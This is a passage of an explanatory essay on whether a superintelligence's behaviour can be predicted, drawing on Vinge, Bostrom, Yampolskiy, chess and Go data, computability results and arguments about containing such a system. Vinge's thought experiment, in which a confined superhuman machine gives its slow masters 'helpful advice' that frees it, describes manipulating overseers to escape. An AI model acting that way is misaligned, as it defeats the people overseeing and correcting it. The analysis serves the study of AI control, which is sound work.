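# Can the behaviour of a superintelligence be predicted, and is speculating about it theology?

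## What is being asked about superintelligence and prediction

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether people can reliably predict anything about what such an agent would do. Some hold that humans cannot, by definition, predict a mind so much more capable than their own. Others reason in detail about what goals it would have and how it would pursue them. Their critics call this theology or armchair psychology.

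### The basic terms

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design even better machines.

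In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Most later writers start from this definition. It leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they do worse than one human brain; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. People have long experience of forecasting what firms and governments do, but under Bostrom's definition this is not experience of a superintelligence.

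Nobody has experience of a superintelligence yet. On his homepage, Bostrom still places its birth in the future, though "presumably not very far off", so every claim about its behaviour extrapolates from something else. Both definitions only rank abilities, and they don't establish whether a human could foresee what the more able party will do. Anyone who calls a superintelligence unpredictable "by definition" therefore needs a further argument.

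An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, without a person directing each step. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone values for itself but which averts trouble that would interfere with things people do value. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". This describes how well an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it has, so a very intelligent agent could in principle have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on one Philippine island. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that the problem of predicting such agents "need not be intractable", even where humans cannot fully analyse their thinking.

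### Where the question came from

The case for unpredictability owes most to Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the technological sense of "singularity" to his January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He borrowed the idea of a singularity from black holes. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity in a black hole's centre, "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge's concern in 1983 was partly about writing fiction. He said that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

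Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA sponsored. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate past that event felt "an opaque wall across the future". He had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two afterwards, and the main one was the rise of humankind among the animals.

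The essay supports the wall mainly by distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running faster, while strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind. Vinge illustrated the difference by arguing that a dog's mind run at very high speed would not reach a human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's life. He described strongly superhuman beings as able to copy and merge pieces of themselves and to communicate much faster than speech. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate and unchanging minds.

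These already describe what lies behind the wall, and the essay contains bolder descriptions. Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge does not say what the advice would be, but predicting an escape is still a substantial claim about what the machine would do.

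On a mailing list in 1997, Dan Clemmensen defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, which he took to be Vinge's definition. Bostrom (1997) objected in *Re: Black Goo*, before the best-known debate on this definition, that it made the singularity relative to the observer. If one person found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the later period, no singularity would occur for that person, however fast technology accelerated. He suggested calling the limit of foresight "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the acceleration.

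The next year, the economist Robin Hanson organised a more formal discussion of the dispute. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, that 13 did, and that Vinge replied before two weeks of open discussion in September 1998. Bostrom used his comment to separate three claims that had been combined under the word "singularity": that the curve of progress becomes almost vertical, that superhuman intelligence arrives, and that nobody can know what comes after. He saw no reason why the third should follow from the other two, and gave some examples of behaviour that he thought predictable. He also pointed out that if nobody can anticipate how present actions affect the period after superintelligence, nobody has a reason to try to make that period go well.

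Several others attacked the same point. Vinge remarked in his reply that people usually doubted machines could equal humans, whereas this group mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson had argued that a creature with general, human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in outline, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, and settled on the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also now took seriously the possibility that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but fed by vast unconscious machinery. The whole would then resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which is fairly easy to imagine. But he said his own intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would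 be unknowable.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found the milder wording hard to object to and questioned the timing instead. He said most people would accept such changes over a billion years, but Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades and the transformation within a few years of that. Later that month, Vinge (1998) wrote in *Singularity: Vinge responds* that his claim left the form of the post-human world entirely open. He still enjoyed guessing at that world, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so, and he ended with a list of scenarios ranked by likelihood.

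Calling something "less understandable" still allows for a great deal of successful prediction, and there would be little left to dispute if Vinge had kept to that claim. But he was still making the stronger claim in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), where he said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this "almost by definition" makes long-term thinking impractical in such a future.

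### Four things one might predict

Much of the disagreement comes from treating prediction as a single thing. A forecaster can try to predict the exact action an agent will take next. A woman makes this kind of action-level prediction when she guesses which dish her brother will order in a restaurant, and if she gets it right, it is because she knows him well.

An outcome-level prediction specifies what an agent will bring about but not how. For example, someone who locks herself out of her flat and calls a locksmith can expect to be indoors within the hour without knowing which tool he will use.

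One can also predict a general tendency, something most agents of a certain kind will do in many situations, without knowing an agent's next action or final goal. An onlooker at a railway station doesn't know where each stranger is going or why, but can predict that nearly all of them will keep hold of their luggage.

One can also predict what will not happen. A van that leaves Edinburgh at noon will not be in London at one o'clock. This prediction rests on facts about roads and vans, and depends little on how clever the driver is. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 symposium, argued similarly that physics and computer science already limit what any machine can do, and Vinge granted that Nielsen's examples showed some clear goals to be unattainable. But the most certain predictions of this kind can also be the least useful. Knowing that a superintelligence cannot signal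 faster than light does not tell anyone whether it would leave people alone.

None of the four requires certainty. Someone who has grounds for thinking one possibility much more likely than another is already predicting. So when a writer says that a superintelligence is unpredictable, it is fair to ask which of the four they mean, and whether they mean that we can't be certain about it or that we can't know anything about it. If Vinge is right about his prisoner, we can predict the outcome without knowing the exact action.

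### What "in principle" can mean

The phrase "cannot be predicted in principle" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that prediction is logically impossible for anyone, however intelligent, because assuming that a successful predictor exists leads to a contradiction. Suppose a man is determined, and able, to do the opposite of whatever he is told he will do. No forecaster, even a divine one, can be right if the man must be told the forecast first.

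"Unpredictable" can also mean impossible to predict for anyone who lacks the computing power, memory or time the task requires. A laptop running a large weather model might finish tomorrow's forecast next week, while a weather service's supercomputer finishes it tonight. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a proof that a predictor could foresee an agent's decisions only if it were as smart as the agent. This is a claim of the same type, because it rules out prediction only by less intelligent predictors.

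On the weakest reading, humans cannot predict a superintelligence's behaviour in practice, with their current knowledge and instruments. Similarly, nobody today can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular afternoon next spring. This is not a limit in principle, though people often talk as if it were. As Bostrom remarks, the prediction horizon is at different distances for different observers, and it can move.

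If the barrier to prediction is logical, nothing can overcome it. If it is a lack of resources, a second machine of comparable power might help, provided people could trust it. If it is practical, the remedy is more research. The comparisons that make the unpredictability claim most persuasive suggest a limit of capacity rather than of logic. A flatworm cannot imagine opera, but people can, so the example shows at most that some minds are too small for some subjects. Vinge's "almost by definition" sounds like a claim about logic, but he supports it with an analogy about capacity, and Hanson disputed that humans stand to a superintelligence as flatworms stand to humans.

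An argument about whether one thing can be predicted, in one sense of "in principle", can therefore succeed without settling the question for other things or other senses. For example, a proof that no human could compute a machine's next action would not show that no human could foresee the eventual outcome of its actions.

### The two charges

People who call detailed speculation about superintelligence "theology" make two complaints, often together. The first is that the speculation resembles religion, because it says that an almost omnipotent being is coming and will save or destroy humanity, and a small group claims to know that being's mind. (In 1998 critics had already used a religious comparison against people who held the opposite view, that the future is unknowable.) The second is that the speculation lacks evidence, since nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the critics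 say that its supposed powers let believers explain away any observation.

The charge of armchair psychology is that people who predict the behaviour of a superintelligence have none to study, so they rely on their imagination. They ask what they would want if they were immensely clever, or what a cold and ambitious person would want, and report the answer as a finding about machines. The alleged mistake is usually called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives or feelings to something without grounds. Bostrom's everyday example is a driver who says that the car didn't want to start this morning.

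Both charges apply only to people who say with confidence what a superintelligence would want or do. The claim of unpredictability, if true, applies equally to everybody, including the writer who expects a superintelligence to seize every resource within reach, the writer who expects it to grow kinder as it grows more intelligent, and the critic who dismisses both and is sure it would only answer questions.

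## The argument that predicting a smarter agent requires being as smart

The simplest argument that nobody can predict a superintelligence starts from what a successful forecaster would have to be like. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of such an agent, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction and takes only a few lines. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

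1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Anyone who can predict those decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The idea is decades older than this proof. Vinge ran into it when he tried to write a story similar to one he had long had in mind, about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, reprints Vinge's account and gives the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's wording of the rule, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.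 To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. Vinge advised writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise or senile.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play at least as well by copying its moves. So programmers who build a program that outplays them can't predict all its moves without a machine's help. This version is more careful than Yampolskiy's because it is about strength at one game, which people can measure, and applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play.

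### All decisions and most decisions

The contradiction arises only if the forecaster predicts every decision correctly. If she can predict nine decisions in ten, she can make those nine herself, but she could still be much less smart than the agent. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible", though he expects such forecasts to be most limited for superintelligences in unfamiliar domains.

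Chess gives an idea of the gap between "most" and "all". In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth ran the program Rybka 3 on thousands of tournament positions and counted how often the human player chose the program's top-ranked move. They grouped the players by Elo rating, a scale on which a good club player has about 1600 points, a master 2200 and a world champion about 2800. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated around 2700 chose the program's top move 56.3% of the time. For players rated around 1600, the figure was 42.9%. A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, so picking at random would match the program's choice about 3% of the time.

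Suppose a grandmaster tries to predict forty moves in a row, with an independent 56.3% chance of getting each one right. She can expect to get 22 or 23 right. Her chance of getting all forty right is 0.563 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 10 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| Forecaster | Right per move | Expected right out of 40 | Chance of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
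| Club player, rating 1600 | 42.9% | 17 | 1 in 500 trillion |
| Grandmaster, rating 2700 | 56.3% | 22 to 23 | 1 in 10 billion |
| One top program forecasting another | 75% | 30 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Imaginary forecaster | 95% | 38 | 1 in 8 |

The 75% comes from *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Regan, 2023), which reports that the best chess programs agree with one another on only 75–80% of first-choice moves at Regan's settings. Even an equally strong player would therefore almost never predict every move of a game.

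These numbers are rough. The players were trying to play well, and some might have matched the program more often if they had been trying to guess its move. Many misses were also harmless, because two moves can be equally good. Treating moves as independent is an idealisation too, as Regan and Haworth point out, because a player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan. At the search depth they used, Rybka was only about as strong as the 2700-rated players. For positions from games between computers, which tend to have more reasonable options, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, project that a 2500-rated player would pick the first choice 48–50% of the time. At 48%, the chance of matching forty moves in a row falls to about 1 in 6 trillion. Even with these corrections, a perfect forecast is out of reach, but a partial one still has some value.

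Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The chess figures don't fit this well. The grandmasters were about level with the program and still disagreed with it on 44% of moves. The club players were more than a thousand points weaker and disagreed on 57%. Most of their disagreement would therefore have been there without any difference in strength. (The club players faced positions from their own games, which may have been easier.)

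Superior ability also doesn't guarantee good predictions of weaker players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that versions of the chess program Leela chose the move a human had played at most 46% of the time. One strong version matched 40% of human moves, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Failing to predict someone is therefore weak evidence that they are smarter than you. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* similarly argues that an AI program can surprise people by searching among options they find hard to handle, even if it is less competent than they are overall. The chess results don't refute the proof, which requires only that a perfect predictor be as smart as the agent.

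### Time, tools and the size of the field

Step 2 assumes that a forecaster who can work out the agent's decision could have made it herself, but she might have been far too slow. The science fiction writer Larry Niven observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character then solves in seconds. A forecaster can also take extra time. Yudkowsky lists other ways to cheat Vinge's law, such as planting a useful object in an earlier chapter or declaring that a clever-sounding plan works, but a forecaster can't use those because she doesn't control real events as an author controls a story.

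Chess players play much better with more time, but the gains shrink. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) compares the quality of play at different speeds. Standard tournament rules give each player about 150 minutes for sixty moves. With 25 minutes, play is about 240 Elo points worse, and with five minutes it is about 575 points worse. Multiplying five minutes by five therefore gains 335 points, but multiplying the resulting 25 minutes by six gains only 240. Regan lists the program Stockfish 16 at 3544 points, about 750 above world championship level. If the returns keep shrinking, a grandmaster with a week for each move would come closer to Stockfish but might never reach it. Extra time helps a human most in predicting what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster. It also helps only if the human can finish the forecast before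 the agent acts, as when engineers pause a system in a laboratory.

The proof can deal with such cases only if "smart" in step 3 covers speed. But then a slow forecaster can be right about every decision without being as smart as the agent, and the contradiction disappears. If speed doesn't count, step 4 is no longer obviously true, because the definition would have to rank the superintelligence above a person with unlimited time and paper. A reader commenting on Arbital's page makes this objection about Deep Blue, whose calculations a person could in principle work through by hand.

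The definition in step 4 also compares the superintelligence with a single person, so it leaves open what a team, or a person with another machine, could foresee. In "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, people could consult as many programs as they liked before choosing a move. Regan, Biswas and Zhou estimate that play in three of the finals was at about 3106 Elo, compared with 2985 for the leading programs of the time playing alone. So people with machines can do better than either could alone, though in chess, programs on their own had roughly caught up by 2013.

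The proof also moves from decisions in general to intelligence in general, but a forecaster may know only one field. Someone who could predict all of a superintelligence's chess moves would play chess as well as it does but might be hopeless at medicine. Prediction is easy in some fields, such as Arbital's example of tic-tac-toe. People can play it perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Chess leaves more room for superior play, though perhaps not unlimited room. In notes for a University at Buffalo course, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan calls it plausible that the best current programs could score at least a quarter of the points against any opponent. That would put perfect play no more than about 200 Elo points above them.

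Business, politics and human psychology have no such known ceiling. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all the strategies open to it, and says this is likely to get worse as the domain gets richer. It adds that even a tic-tac-toe program exists in the real world. If the program could turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, the rules of tic-tac-toe would no longer limit what it could do. The forecast of a draw therefore depends on the agent having no options outside the game.

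### Recognising an answer and finding it

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have come up with themselves. This matters for the proof because a forecaster may not have to work out the agent's decision unaided. If another program gives her a short list of candidates, she may be able to pick out the right one.

The best-known case is the Go match in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, according to accounts collected in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone using that move at 1 in 10,000. As Google Arts & Culture explains, this figure was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. Nobody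 measured how well people could predict AlphaGo's moves. The figure isn't a measure of superhuman insight either, since Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he won, had the same estimated probability.

Move 37 at first puzzled Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who was advising the AlphaGo team. After about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the 18 black stones already on the board, according to a press report reproduced on cur.at. Finding the move was harder, even for AlphaGo. A commentator quoted in *Learning to Play* (2026) examined the match data at DeepMind and saw that the program had not been considering move 37 a few moves earlier. It found the move only after White played move 36. A forecaster with exactly AlphaGo's abilities would probably have failed to predict move 37 a few moves earlier. Professionals have since studied the patterns that AlphaGo and its successor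 play, and some are now standard at the top level.

Researchers have also tried to teach people a program's ideas directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts that were new to human chess but that people could learn, and collected positions illustrating each one, along with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, tried to solve such positions, studied examples and then tried again. All four improved, though Schut and colleagues stress that the study was small. Because the method selected teachable concepts, the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn. It does suggest that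 experts can learn to foresee more, even against a program they have no hope of beating.

Mathematics provides a more extreme case. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it was about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Nobody could have written it out in advance, yet a day later people knew it was correct.

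They could know this because the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the check. Experts had already vetted the short formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. People therefore had to understand the statement and the checkers, but not the proof itself.

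Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) is a draft guide for human readers, which Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not yet prove. By then Rubinstein's own machine checks of the full Lean proof had finished without errors.

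Claude is not a superintelligence, and checking a result is different from predicting it, but the case shows that people can judge what a machine produces before they rely on it, even if they could not have foreseen it. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because people can check a proof without trying it out on the world, which they can't do with a plan to reform an economy. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where an agent relies on facts that people don't have, so that they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Its example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. That person would see no reason to expect it to cool a house, and would notice the cold air only once somebody built one and switched it on, which could be too late if the plan were a dangerous one.

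### The part of the argument that holds

A narrower version of the argument avoids these objections. Suppose an agent consistently does better than a woman at some task, and she has the same options as it does. If she could predict all of its choices without help and in time to copy them, she could do equally well. She does worse, so she must be failing to predict some of them. The choices she misses can't all be trivial, like picking between two equally good moves, because then she could match the agent's results by copying the rest.

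The program's advantage over the club players in Regan and Haworth's data lay in the moves they missed. They chose the move it ranked first 43% of the time, but by the standard Elo formula a player so much weaker would score only about one point in 500 games against it.

The argument establishes that people cannot reliably predict, without help and in time, the choices that make the agent superior. It doesn't establish how many such choices there are, and there may be one in a whole game or one in every sentence the agent writes.

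Yampolskiy draws the larger conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This requires the further premise that some of the unpredicted choices could do harm. That is plausible for an agent with wide powers, but it doesn't follow from the proof, which applies equally to a chess program that can only move pieces. The programmers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could not name their programs' moves in advance, but they correctly expected the programs to try to win. Yampolskiy himself predicts in his conclusion that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, whatever their final goals are.

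## What computation theory and self-reference rule out

Some arguments for unpredictability rest on results about programs that hold for every forecaster, however intelligent, so they don't depend on comparing the forecaster's intelligence with the agent's. Alongside his own proof, Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem and Stephen Wolfram's claim that for many processes nobody can find out the result without going through every step.

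### Why no program can check every program

Some programs finish their work and halt, while others run forever. A program that adds two numbers halts, but a program that counts upwards with no instruction to stop does not. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. This is the halting problem, and the proof is short:

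1. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker. Given any program's code and any input, Checker always answers in a finite time, and always correctly, whether the program would halt on that input.
2. Now write a second program, Contrary, which contains Checker. Contrary takes a program's code as its input and uses Checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own code. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary halts.
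3. Run Contrary on its own code. If Checker's answer is that Contrary halts, Contrary loops forever. If Checker's answer is that Contrary runs forever, Contrary halts.
4. Checker is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. But a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never, and waiting longer will not always show which.

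In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this to dangerous machines. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then opens the floodgates of a dam if T finishes. The new program opens the floodgates if and only if T halts on I. So if a procedure could decide, for every program, whether it would ever open the floodgates, it would also solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. The argument works for any other action, harmful or not.

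Pérez-Acle (2026) finds the same one-sidedness in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, which considers a gatekeeper who must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check. The gatekeeper can catch every program that breaks a rule such as "never open the safe" by watching programs run, but no system of evidence can clear every program that keeps the rule. For the rule "every customer must eventually get an answer", evidence cannot always show that a program breaks the rule or that it keeps it, because a customer who is still waiting might get an answer later, and there is always another customer to check.

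Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises all this. It covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. To see why, suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and that some program Q has it. Write a program that silently runs T on I and then behaves exactly like Q. This program has the property if T halts and lacks it if T doesn't, so deciding the property would again solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, choose a Q that lacks it.)

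Alfonseca and colleagues inferred from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that the theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program is written or how long it takes to run. Fox argues that people would hesitate to call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. If intelligence depends partly on speed, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it and the proof fails. Intelligence could still be undecidable, because some properties outside the theorem are undecidable as well.

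### Particular programs and restricted classes

These theorems are about procedures that must work for every program. As Fox stresses, they don't rule out determining what a particular program does. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints the date and halts can see that it is harmless.

Other short programs are much harder. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. There are no exceptions below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program will pass any test of reasonable length. A proof of the conjecture, however, would show that it is safe.

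People have settled some hard cases of whether a machine will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of idealised computers with only five internal states. When they wrote, about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. No single method works for machines of every size, but people can keep finding new methods for particular machines.

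Fixing the program does not always make its behaviour decidable, because its inputs may vary. A laptop's operating system is one program, but it runs whatever software the owner installs. No procedure can decide, for all possible software, whether the laptop will ever delete the owner's photographs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would be similar, since it could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input. But an agent that can run any program need not run every program it comes across.

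A gatekeeper can also avoid having to judge every program by admitting only those it can prove safe. According to Pérez-Acle, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding extensions to the core of an operating system, works this way. This approach rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many for a very crude rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. On millions of tiny model programs, the rule never admitted an unsafe one, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

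Alfonseca and colleagues think that such restrictions are no use for a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with the whole world as its input. This is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. People could require the agent to supply a proof that each program it wants to run is harmless. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and an agent with superhuman abilities should be good at finding them. The weak point is that, although a computer can recognise an event such as "opens the safe", nobody has a formal definition of harming people that would let it recognise harm.

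### Time limits

If a program is limited to a fixed number of steps, the problem becomes decidable. We can find out whether it opens the safe within a million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps.

A checker that is always right must take roughly the whole time limit on some programs, even very short ones. Pérez-Acle proves this with another program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program runs the checker on its own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives well within the time limit is therefore wrong.

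Every real computer has finite memory, which makes all questions about its behaviour decidable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states, so after that many steps it must have repeated one, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of states. But a machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation required.

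### Computational irreducibility and coarser questions

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working out its position on each day in between. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes as much work as carrying out all million. He suggested that irreducibility is why people fail to model so many complex systems.

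Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At each step, a rule sets every cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some produce patterns that look random, and one, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether one could predict such systems in less detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, which physicists call coarse-graining, and looked for a rule that governed the symbols. They accepted a rule only if it always gave the same result as running the original system in full and coarse-graining it afterwards. The method worked for 240 of the 256 rules.

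Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and wrote 1 for a block that contained only 1s, and 0 for any other block. The symbols then follow rule 128, under which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1s, so an unbroken run of 1s loses one symbol at each end at every step. We can therefore predict, without running either rule, that a run of 101 full blocks will be gone after 51 steps of rule 128, or 153 steps of rule 146.

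The result is weaker for systems that are known to be irreducible, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is one of them. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the simplest rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it captures only the absence of the pattern 01010 after the start, which they call trivial. They also describe an artificial system in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict.

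So an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects, but coarse-graining may not answer the question that matters to the forecaster. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office room, where the path of each of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> air molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. People can still predict the room's temperature, because the details average out. The details of an agent's behaviour may not average out, since one decision out of millions could have most of the consequences.

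### Running a copy

Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a faster computer can still go through the same steps sooner. If an agent is a deterministic program, and someone has its exact code and inputs, she can run a copy and see every decision it makes. She needs at least as much computing power as the original uses, and a faster machine or a head start to get the answer in advance. She doesn't need to understand the program, and she doesn't need to be as smart as the agent unless she and her computer count as a single forecaster under the argument from definition.

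Running a copy of a program to predict its behaviour works well for a program that solves a puzzle in a laboratory, but much less well for an agent that reads the news and talks to strangers, because the forecaster would need to know the news and the strangers' replies in advance. The copy would also be a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues note that a harm test must itself be harmless, so any such simulation has to happen in isolation, but Vinge doubted that people could keep such a machine confined.

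### Legg's theorem

A forecaster who doesn't have the code must learn from what the agent has done so far. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied this problem for endless sequences of 0s and 1s. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor is a program that guesses each symbol from the ones before it. It "learns" the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

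Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof uses the same trick as Turing's. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence it produces is hardly more complex than the predictor, yet the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits, and cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits. A predictor only slightly more complex than *n* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*.

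If a program could in principle describe how a person makes forecasts, including her use of notes and computers, then Legg's theorem implies that there are patterns of behaviour only slightly more complex than she is that she will never learn to predict, so no human can learn to predict every possible machine.

We can infer little from this about whether she could predict a particular machine. Legg shows that very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random binary digits followed by endless zeros, a program that always guesses zero will make about half a million mistakes and then no more. Those early mistakes matter if a single one could be disastrous. Complexity in this sense is also different from intelligence. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, given enough time, whereas a huge table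 of random digits is very complex but can't do anything clever.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that if some program can, from some point on, produce the *n*th symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, then one fixed and fairly simple predictor with unlimited time will learn the sequence. Any machine that people could build would produce its behaviour much faster than that. A human forecaster's main limit is therefore time. The trick of reversing her guess still works against her, because reversing a guess takes hardly longer than making it. A forecaster with limited time will fail on some behaviour that takes only slightly longer to produce than her forecasts do.

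### An agent that avoids prediction

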